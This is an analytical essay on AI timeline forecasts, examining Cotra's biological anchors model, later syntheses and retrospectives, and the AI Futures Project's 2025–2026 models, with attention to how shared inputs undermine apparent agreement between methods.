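| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

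Todd's LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was well above the averages for experts, superforecasters and the public. A year before the forecast date, the actual result was already more than double his figure. No weighted average of the three groups could have come near that result, because any mean or median lies within the range of its inputs. Only extremizing could have produced a high enough forecast, and someone would have had to know in advance whether to adjust up or down.

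One of Todd's comparisons is weaker than he makes it sound. He says that most forecasters expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes to its benchmark on 8 May. That exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours, but not the experts' 3.4 or the superforecasters' 3.5. With more than seven months of the year left, the experts' and superforecasters' medians still looked likely to prove too low.

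In the December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, which mathematicians may take years to validate fully. Even if the solution is correct, it doesn't refute the median forecast, because a forecaster with a median of 2054 can still give the next two years a small chance. Todd himself thought such an early solution unlikely, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

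Todd also reports several exceptions. Leaders of AI companies erred in the opposite direction. What they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months, so including them in an average would have cancelled some of the error. Todd's own revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so the shared error was limited to what AI systems can do and what customers would pay for them.

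Another set of forecasts was more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey about benchmark results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. They forecast 60% for OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, where the result was 72.6%, and were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Forecasters were therefore sometimes close, though the sizeable misses in this set were underestimates.

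Earlier surveys don't show a permanent bias toward caution. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the researchers' forecasts in the 2016 AI Impacts survey "just right" in its broadest summary of how they had done by 2022. Grace and colleagues found that researchers had moved their forecasts later for 15 of 18 tasks that AI Impacts included in both 2016 and 2023.

The misses in Todd's comparison are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. Todd attributes many of his own to one judgement. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and anyone who made the same compromise would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and revenue together. By the end of 2025 Todd had switched to the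 faster trend, and he says his forecasts became more accurate. If progress slowed, the forecasts of everyone who made the same switch would be too high at once.

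## Biological anchors and the first pooled AI timelines, 2020 to 2024

The best-known model of AI timelines in the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was probably the largest funder of AI safety work. Its median date for transformative AI was about 2052, and within two years Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but enough time has passed to compare several of its inputs with what happened, which nobody can do yet for newer forecasts.

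### Six estimates of one requirement

Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much. She measured computation in total arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train.

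Since nobody had trained a transformative system, Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. She counted this in six ways, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022) summarises them.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
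|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
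| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's, as listed in Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights for the short and long horizons. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

The three network anchors, which carry most of the weight, come from one formula:

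training computation = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and assumed that an AI system would need ten times as many, because existing designs seemed less sophisticated. Based on the largest networks of the time, she estimated that such a system would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger networks need more data, and she used experiments on smaller ones to estimate how much more. If training took one data point per parameter and each data point lasted 30 seconds, it would require 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³², operations.

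The effective horizon is the number of seconds per data point, or roughly how much work the system must do before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. For customer service calls, it might be a few seconds, since a trainer can judge most replies individually. For abilities that evolution shaped over generations, it might be years. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

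Cotra then assigned less probability to very low compute requirements. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 10²⁴ in 32 years. That is not much more than developers had already used to train systems such as AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, and none of those systems had transformed the world. Human designs also tend to be less efficient than nature's. According to Epoch AI, Cotra settled on 10²⁸ operations for the lifetime anchor and also raised the genome anchor because no existing system was transformative.

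For example, if the estimate is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10²⁷ with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), deleting everything below 10²⁴ removes 16% of the probability and makes the median about four times higher. Until a large training run succeeds, this kind of evidence can only push the estimate up, because each run that falls short counts against some of the low values.

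Cotra combined the anchors as a mixture. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism was of this "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* (2022). A comment on the review raised the alternative of multiplying the anchors, but that would have been a poor fit because they are rival accounts of one quantity and at most one can be right.

The mixture spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Partly for that reason, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) doubted that her arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

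### The inputs every anchor shared

The anchors differ only in how much computation they require. To turn those amounts into dates, Cotra applied the same three trends to all of them, apart from a limit on algorithmic progress that varied by anchor. She assumed that:

- the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, until it had fallen a millionfold
- spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country
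- better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years or so.

A simplified version of Cotra's model shows what happens if one of these is wrong. It starts from GPT-3's 10²³ operations in 2020 and assumes the three trends continue at constant rates. It omits the faster spending growth she expected before 2025 and the limits she expected later, which would shift the result in opposite directions.

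| Anchor | Date if algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years | Date if they double every year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2029 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2036 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2037 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2040 |
| Long horizon | 2056 | 2044 |
| Evolution | 2066 | 2051 |

Every date moves 32% closer to 2020. Although the median requirements differ by a factor of ten trillion, neither that variety nor changing the weights protects against an error in the rate of algorithmic progress.

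Cotra's full calculation gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She also published a conservative version with a median of about 2090 and an aggressive one with a median of about 2040.

All six anchors also assume that enough computation would lead to transformative AI. Cotra argued for this assumption on the grounds that researchers had proposed many successful algorithms decades before anyone could afford to run them at scale, and that performance improved predictably as networks grew. Computation had also grown far more than algorithmic efficiency. It had increased by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, while efficiency had increased by a factor of 44 since 2012 by the measure she used. Lin questioned the assumption in *Biological Anchors External Review*, giving reasons why the architectures of 2022 might never reach general intelligence at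 any size.

Some later models used an entirely different method to estimate the computation requirement but kept the other components. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* doesn't use biology, but like Cotra's model it combines a requirement with projections of algorithmic progress, investment and the cost of computation. In 2023 it gave a median of 2033. If the two models had agreed, that would have been some evidence about the requirement but very little about the projected trends.

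### Karnofsky's synthesis

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, combined the available forecasts into his own. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His summary listed nine in-depth analyses, three of which gave probabilities by date.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
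| Biological anchors | more than 10% | just over 50% | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky | more than 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

The semi-informative priors came from Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, who mostly ignored the details of AI. He treated the history of the field as a series of failed attempts and estimated how likely the next one was to succeed. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is 1/(n + 2). With one attempt a year since 1956, the rule gives a 20% chance of success between 2020 and 2036. But it assumes that the first attempt had a 50% chance. If that chance was 1% instead, the 20% falls to 9%. Davidson tried many such variations, including ones that count attempts by researchers' time or computation.

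Of the three sources, Davidson's depended least on trends in computation, and it alone disagreed with the other two. Karnofsky seems to have given it little weight. The other two put the chance by 2060 at about 50%, so a mixture with much weight on Davidson's 13% would have been well below Karnofsky's figure. For 2100, a mixture with about 15% of the weight on Davidson's estimate and the rest split equally between the other two would match Karnofsky's forecast.

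Karnofsky didn't publish any weights. A team that set out to find faults in his synthesis in 2022 recommended that he explain how he got from the sources to the forecast, but otherwise found his numbers reasonable. Their check was fairly rough, though. They fitted a smooth curve to each source, and the curve for biological anchors gave only a 40% chance by 2060, although Cotra's own median was about 2050.

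The red team also pointed out that six of the nine pieces came from Open Philanthropy. Colleagues who discuss each other's drafts are likely to share judgements about which assumptions are reasonable, although outside experts had reviewed several of the pieces. Karnofsky wrote that Cotra's model was the biggest input to his thinking apart from his trust in other people's views, so his estimate of 50% by 2060 only weakly confirms her 47% by 2050.

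### Epoch's review of 2023

In a 2023 literature review, Epoch AI published the weights it gave to different timeline forecasts. It separated forecasts from explicit models from those based on judgement, and eight staff members rated how much they trusted each forecast.

| Model | Kind | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Inside view | 2052 | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors | Outside view | after 2100 | 28% |
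| Phase transitions in economic history | Outside view | after 2100 | 16% |
| Count of past insights | Outside view | after 3000 | 3% |
| Whole brain emulation | Inside view | 2064 | 3% |

An inside-view model reasons from the details of AI, such as algorithms and computing power, while an outside-view model relies on broader base rates. The phase-transition model, for instance, is based on how often the world economy has shifted to a much faster mode of growth. The inside-view models gave earlier dates and had more in common with one another. Even whole brain emulation, which would copy a human brain in software, requires hardware to become affordable for some project.

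The weighted average of the models had a median of 2089, with a 27% chance by 2050. These results depended heavily on who set the weights. By Epoch AI's published figures, the staff member who gave biological anchors 83% of the weight would have gotten about 41% by 2050, and the one who gave them 14% would have gotten about 16%.

Epoch AI used a linear average because each model starts from different assumptions, so a model's weight can represent the probability that its assumptions are right. This works if exactly one set of assumptions is right. But two models can both be sound, or all five can be wrong, and Epoch gave no weight to the possibility that all five were wrong. Cotra had reserved 10% for the possibility that all of her models were wrong, but only in ways that would make the dates later.

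For the judgement-based forecasts, Epoch AI took a geometric mean of odds and got a median of 2045. It gave the most weight to Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, and the next most to the forecasting site Metaculus. The 44-year gap between this median and the one for the published models shows that the forecasters were not simply averaging those models. Epoch AI thought most forecasters were probably taking an inside view based on recent progress, and noted that Samotsvety's forecast had moved earlier largely because the team had shifted from outside-view models to inside-view ones.

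The two groups of forecasts overlapped, so pooling them would have counted biological anchors at least twice. The judgement-based group included Karnofsky's forecast and Cotra's own, which together had 29% of that group's weight. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra wrote that her 2020 results had been close to her overall view at the time, since other ways of thinking about timelines did little to change it. Her new median of 2040 came from the same model with revised inputs. Epoch AI's staff also tended to trust her personal forecast more if they trusted her model.

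AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought specialists and experienced forecasters together, also gave forecasts close to Cotra's, but these may not be independent support for hers. The median expert gave general AI a 9% chance by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 87% by 2100, and the first two figures are within a percentage point of Cotra's. Epoch AI judged that year that her report had probably had a major influence on AI safety researchers, and many of the tournament's experts would have known its median. The tournament's superforecasters gave lower probabilities of 1%, 21% and 75% for the same years.

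A broader 2024 review collected recent predictions from surveys, prominent individuals and models, and found that most medians were 10 to 40 years away. It traced many of them to the scaling hypothesis, the assumption that neural networks will become arbitrarily capable mainly through more computing power. The review treated their rough agreement as a reason to prepare for early dates, but warned that forecasters may copy each other. It also mentioned Platt's law, the wry observation that forecasters always seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away, which Cotra's 2020 estimate of 2050 fits exactly.

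### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2021 that the biological anchors method was unsound. In his view, an AI system need not use about as much computation as a brain or evolution did, since engineers might find an algorithm that needs far less. He also expected new discoveries to change AI too much for a forecast to represent them as a steady rate of algorithmic progress.

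*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues on Yudkowsky's behalf that, if he was right, adding anchors would not help. Averaging removes noise when each estimate is a reasonable attempt at the answer, but not when the process that generates the estimates is faulty. The essay's main example is the evolution anchor, where nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. It argues that if worms have no bearing on how humans became intelligent, the method's other estimates deserve less trust too.

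The same essay compares the model to a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies several guesses. With five guesses, each wrong by a factor of 2 in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7. If all five err in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 32. If one guess has no connection to reality, the answer is unreliable however good the other guesses are.

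Karnofsky replied that most of Yudkowsky's critique concerned assumptions that Cotra hadn't made. On his blog, Cold Takes, he emphasised conclusions that depend on fewer of her estimates. AI models would reach a size comparable to the human brain within about a decade, and if her trends continued, even the most extreme requirements for training compute would probably become affordable this century. Read this way, the anchors could serve as a soft upper limit on the date of transformative AI, because training one enormous model is a brute-force method and a new discovery would only bring the date forward.

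That is a better argument than one for 2052 in particular, but it still depends on assumptions. Lin objected that evolution's computation is an upper limit only if researchers can specify a set of designs that contains a working one and can be searched efficiently. Nobody knew how to do that. An upper limit also doesn't limit how early transformative AI might arrive, which was Yudkowsky's main concern.

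### What the retrospectives found

Scott Alexander explained the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and revisited it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), both on Astral Codex Ten. He found that Cotra had been right about much that her critics doubted. Progress came largely from bigger data centres, and she had forecast spending and hardware prices quite well. But effective compute, which adjusts computation for better algorithms, had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected 3.6-fold.

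The main reason was algorithmic progress. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimated that it had tripled every year. On a logarithmic scale, that input accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. The rest came from smaller errors, which also made her growth rate too low.

Her estimate relied mostly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the oldest model had halved about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly optimise for something that doesn't exist yet. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching an old image model is an easy task.

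The simplified calculation above gives a medium-horizon date of 2049. With Hernandez and Brown's rate it would be 2043, and with efficiency tripling every year it would be 2035. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about six years of the error, and the study's slower rate for another eight. With efficiency tripling every year, even the evolution anchor gives 2044, well before her median.

Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Much of her effort and of the public argument went into the anchors, but Alexander reports that dropping all of them except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The anchors' compute requirements spanned a huge range, but the model applied a fixed rate of algorithmic progress to all of them. In 2022, Hobbhahn criticized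 the model for giving such inputs single values instead of distributions, and he proposed a doubling time of 1.3 to 1.6 years for algorithmic progress. That was closer, but it still implies growth of at most 1.7-fold a year.

Yudkowsky's record in the retrospectives is mixed. Alexander has so far not seen the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected, but credits him with arguing that AI would arrive before 2050 either way, because existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find better ones. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* gives him more credit. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, which lets a model work longer on each question, and argues that this changed the scaling relationship Cotra relied on.

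The date the model should have given is harder to determine. In 2023, Davidson published a successor that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox reran it in 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements and got about 2030. Alexander thinks this vindicates the framework because 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect.

But those expectations are not results, and some of them derive from the same framework. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, praised Cotra's framework and reportedly built on it, replacing the biological anchors with his own estimate of the computation required. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave a median of 2050 in spring 2026, though for a demanding milestone. The error in algorithmic progress can be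 measured, but it is still unknown whether correcting it gives the right year.

One reader of Alexander's article suggested that a correct figure for algorithmic progress might not have changed Cotra's conclusion. If her 2020 model had given a date of 2030, the reader argued, social pressure might have led her to adjust other inputs until the date sounded reasonable. There is no direct evidence that she would have done this, and she published a version of the model that let readers change the inputs. Still, her results were close to what she already believed, and forecasters are less likely to look for errors when the answer seems plausible.

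## The AI Futures forecasts, 2025 to August 2026: three methods that agreed

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and overtakes humans at every kind of mental work within about a year. The group supported its date with two forecasting methods, whose medians were within a year of each other. By August 2026 it had a new model with three methods, which also agreed. Their agreement made Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, slightly more confident.

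The group publishes its parameters, corrections and internal disagreements, so outsiders can see in unusual detail what its methods have in common.

### Two methods behind *AI 2027*

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies of this system for each of its human engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

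Their simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. At 80% success, the horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025, and they expected it to double about every 4.5 months. They disagreed widely about how long the horizon needed to be. Eli Lifland's median estimate was 10 years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic's was a month and a half of work.

They were also unsure whether the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that growth would slow. The table shows the dates that the median figures imply in the first two cases, counting 2,000 working hours to a year.

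| | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 10 | 16.3 |
| Constant doubling time | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | August 2027 | April 2028 |

One requirement is 80 times the other, but the dates are only eight months apart if growth is superexponential. The full simulation added about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. It then shortened the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research.

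The other method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added the time needed to close the remaining gaps between the benchmark and a real job. Lifland's median gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, were 18 for reaching a long enough time horizon, 3 for handling large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests, 1.4 for working on several projects at once, 1.7 for specialist skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. These total about 42 months, before any speed-up from AI.

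The simulation drew the seven gaps with a positive correlation, because if one turns out to be hard to close, the others probably will too. This was sensible, because independent errors would partly cancel and make the total look more certain than it is.

| Median year for a superhuman coder | Time-horizon method | Benchmark method | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
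| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch | not given | 2032 | 2033 |

Each forecaster's medians differed by at most a year between methods, but medians within the benchmark method differed by up to five years between forecasters. The two methods also overlap heavily. The largest gap in the benchmark method is itself an extension of the time horizon, with the same choice of growth patterns, and both methods use the same kind of simulation for AI's effect on research. When Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after feedback, his medians for the two methods moved from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030. They were a year apart both before and after the revision, so comparing them would not have exposed the problems he fixed.

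### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model and its code, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting value and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date, with a median of 2035.

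The forecasters had treated the 10% as fixed, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. titotal also pointed out that the "exponential" option was superexponential in practice, because the simulation applied research speed-ups to every curve. The speed-up formula, when run backwards, implied that AI had already accelerated research since 2022 by much more than the 3% to 30% that Jurkovic himself estimated.

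titotal didn't accept the benchmark method as a second opinion. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the curve never entered the simulation, which used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. After that stage the method extended the time horizon much as the simpler one did, so most objections to one applied to both.

METR's 11 data points were also too few to settle the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them, and both matched almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon, while the other reached only a few months of work.

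The forecasters acknowledged several mistakes and awarded titotal a $500 bounty, but they still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. One bug, which shifted the median by about nine months, made the code overstate how much AI sped up research between the start and end of the forecast. If AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 halfway through instead of 1.87.

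Lifland still defends superexponential growth. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, he argues that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which it could never become with a constant doubling time. He also thinks that an AI able to do a 100-year task would need few new skills to do a 500-year one, while going from one minute to five takes many more. He now gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, with a wide range of possible rates, which answers the complaint that the rate was fixed at 10%.

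The argument makes it plausible that horizon growth speeds up at some point, but it doesn't show that this happens before AI can replace human coders, which is what matters for the date. Lifland concedes that the shape of the curve is very hard to set.

### The model of December 2025

The group then rebuilt its model around a new milestone, the Automated Coder, which is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a company's computing power, research staff and algorithms, and combines them into effective compute. The group used METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

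The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Where the difference was five years, about two came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised parameters each added about one year. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. The two methods of April 2025 shared the parts that changed, so their agreement gave no sign that the forecast would change.

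The shape of the curve still mattered a great deal. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, assuming a constant doubling time would have moved his forecast for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. He wrote that he was "quite nervous" about relying so much on METR's trend and would rather extrapolate coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) if someone had measured it regularly.

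Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates earlier again that April. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cut their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), because METR had revised its tests and added new models, and the horizon was growing faster than they had assumed.

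Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change makes the forecast about six months earlier. The model's test result was also among the data behind the faster trend, so the same model moved his forecast earlier in two ways. Making both changes may be justified if his impression came from abilities that METR's tests don't measure, but the two effects aren't separate evidence.

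### Three ways to set one requirement

The 16 August 2026 update added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives to the time horizon. All three methods estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The model then simulates the growth of effective compute to find when it reaches that amount.

The time-horizon method is unchanged. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it has huge weaknesses, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, and the answer can change the forecast date drastically.

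The uplift method uses an existing part of the model, which estimates the coding tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute and how much faster engineers work as a result. Three settings determine this relationship: the uplift today, the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, and the level of effective compute at which AI can do the full range of them. Previously, the horizon trend fixed the third setting. Now the forecaster can instead state how fast uplift is growing today, and the model calculates the level consistent with that growth rate.

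The revenue method relates the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per AI model. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which is rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, and the authors adjust for these only by judgement. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expect a slowdown and use median growth rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, a tenfold error in the guessed revenue moves the forecast date by 15 months.

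The group runs the model separately with each method, then mixes the three distributions using each author's weights. Coding uplift gets the most weight because the value needed for an Automated Coder is clearer and its trend is closer to a plain exponential. Agreement between the methods doesn't narrow the mixture, so the forecasters have to add any extra confidence afterwards.

### The uplift calculation by hand

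Lifland and colleagues also give a version of the uplift method that needs only three numbers. It tracks uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI gives no help, and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 when counted from August 2026.

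| Present uplift | Doubling time | Required uplift | Doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 4.95 | September 2028 |

The 32x figure is the full model's median for the required uplift. The authors think the true value is a little lower, because the model doesn't allow for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than humans would. The date is not very sensitive to this choice, which is an advantage over the time horizon, where candidate values differ by factors of ten or more.

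The present uplift is harder to estimate. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, based on an experiment by METR. At the high end, Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labour from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher.

The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. If that survey is dated to when the trend would have reached the model's level, the seven months become about a year and the doubling time becomes 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt,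 who both felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

The authors expect that Anthropic's staff overestimate their uplift, but argue that a constant bias wouldn't affect the doubling time. That holds if the staff exaggerate the excess (uplift minus 1) by the same factor in every survey. Kokotajlo's own uplift figure of 2x cuts the reported excess from 3 to 1, so to keep the bias constant he would also have to cut the earlier excess from 0.25 to about 0.08. If the earlier answers were about right and only the later ones were inflated, the excess grew fourfold in about a year. The doubling time would then be about 6 months, and the date would move to late 2028.

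### How independent the methods were

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied, which the group then calculated. He took the agreement as some reason to be somewhat more confident.

| Shared input | Time horizon | Coding uplift | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated growth of effective compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
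| ECI | The model's usual unit for effective compute | Same unit, plus Anthropic's version of the index to adjust survey dates | Same unit, and the scale against which revenue is fitted |
| Anthropic's data | Claude models are among those METR tests | Staff surveys | Revenue growth |
| Kokotajlo's guesses | Required horizon, doubling time, shape of the curve | Present uplift and its doubling time | Required revenue and current growth rate |

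The methods rely on largely separate measurements. Unrepresentative test tasks at METR wouldn't affect Anthropic's sales, and engineers' overenthusiasm wouldn't lengthen a measured time horizon. Agreement between the methods is therefore some evidence against a large error in any one dataset.

Agreement between the three methods gives no protection against an error in the growth of effective compute. The model treats the ECI as a rescaled logarithm of effective compute, so all three trends depend on effective compute. If it grew half as fast as expected, each method's requirement would take about twice as long to reach, and the three dates would still agree. The authors found a smaller error of this kind in earlier versions of the code, which assumed that AI was not yet speeding up AI research and so made the forecasts too early. The error was in the simulation that all three methods shared,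 so comparing the methods could not have exposed it.

Heavy use of Anthropic's data is easier to defend, since the milestone concerns the leading company and Anthropic has a good claim to be that company. Still, an exceptional year at one company can raise its revenue, its engineers' reported uplift and the top of METR's chart together, so a rise in all three may reflect a single event.

Kokotajlo's own guesses also connect the methods. In April, working mainly from the time horizon, he estimated mid-2028. In August, he chose a present uplift and a doubling time that lead to May 2028 in the simple version. Someone who already expects 2028 may find a 5-month doubling time more reasonable than one of 3 or 10 months, though both datasets may in fact support 2028.

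Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have been "subconsciously biased" toward confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, though Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters. Avoiding the results prevents deliberate tuning, but forecasters still know what date they expect, and they can estimate the simple model's result in their heads. A cleaner test would have different people set the parameters for each method without seeing the others' answers.

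By the AI Futures group's grading, the world has moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed of the original scenario, *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in April. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo called this an interesting convergence with the other three methods, but the same group wrote the scenario, chose which predictions to grade and estimated some of the outcomes, including how much AI speeds up research.

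### One model, three levels of confidence

The authors use the same model but draw different conclusions from it. For his all-things-considered forecast, Kokotajlo kept the model's result, made it slightly more confident because the three methods agreed, and moved it one month earlier to reflect the progress of *AI 2027*.

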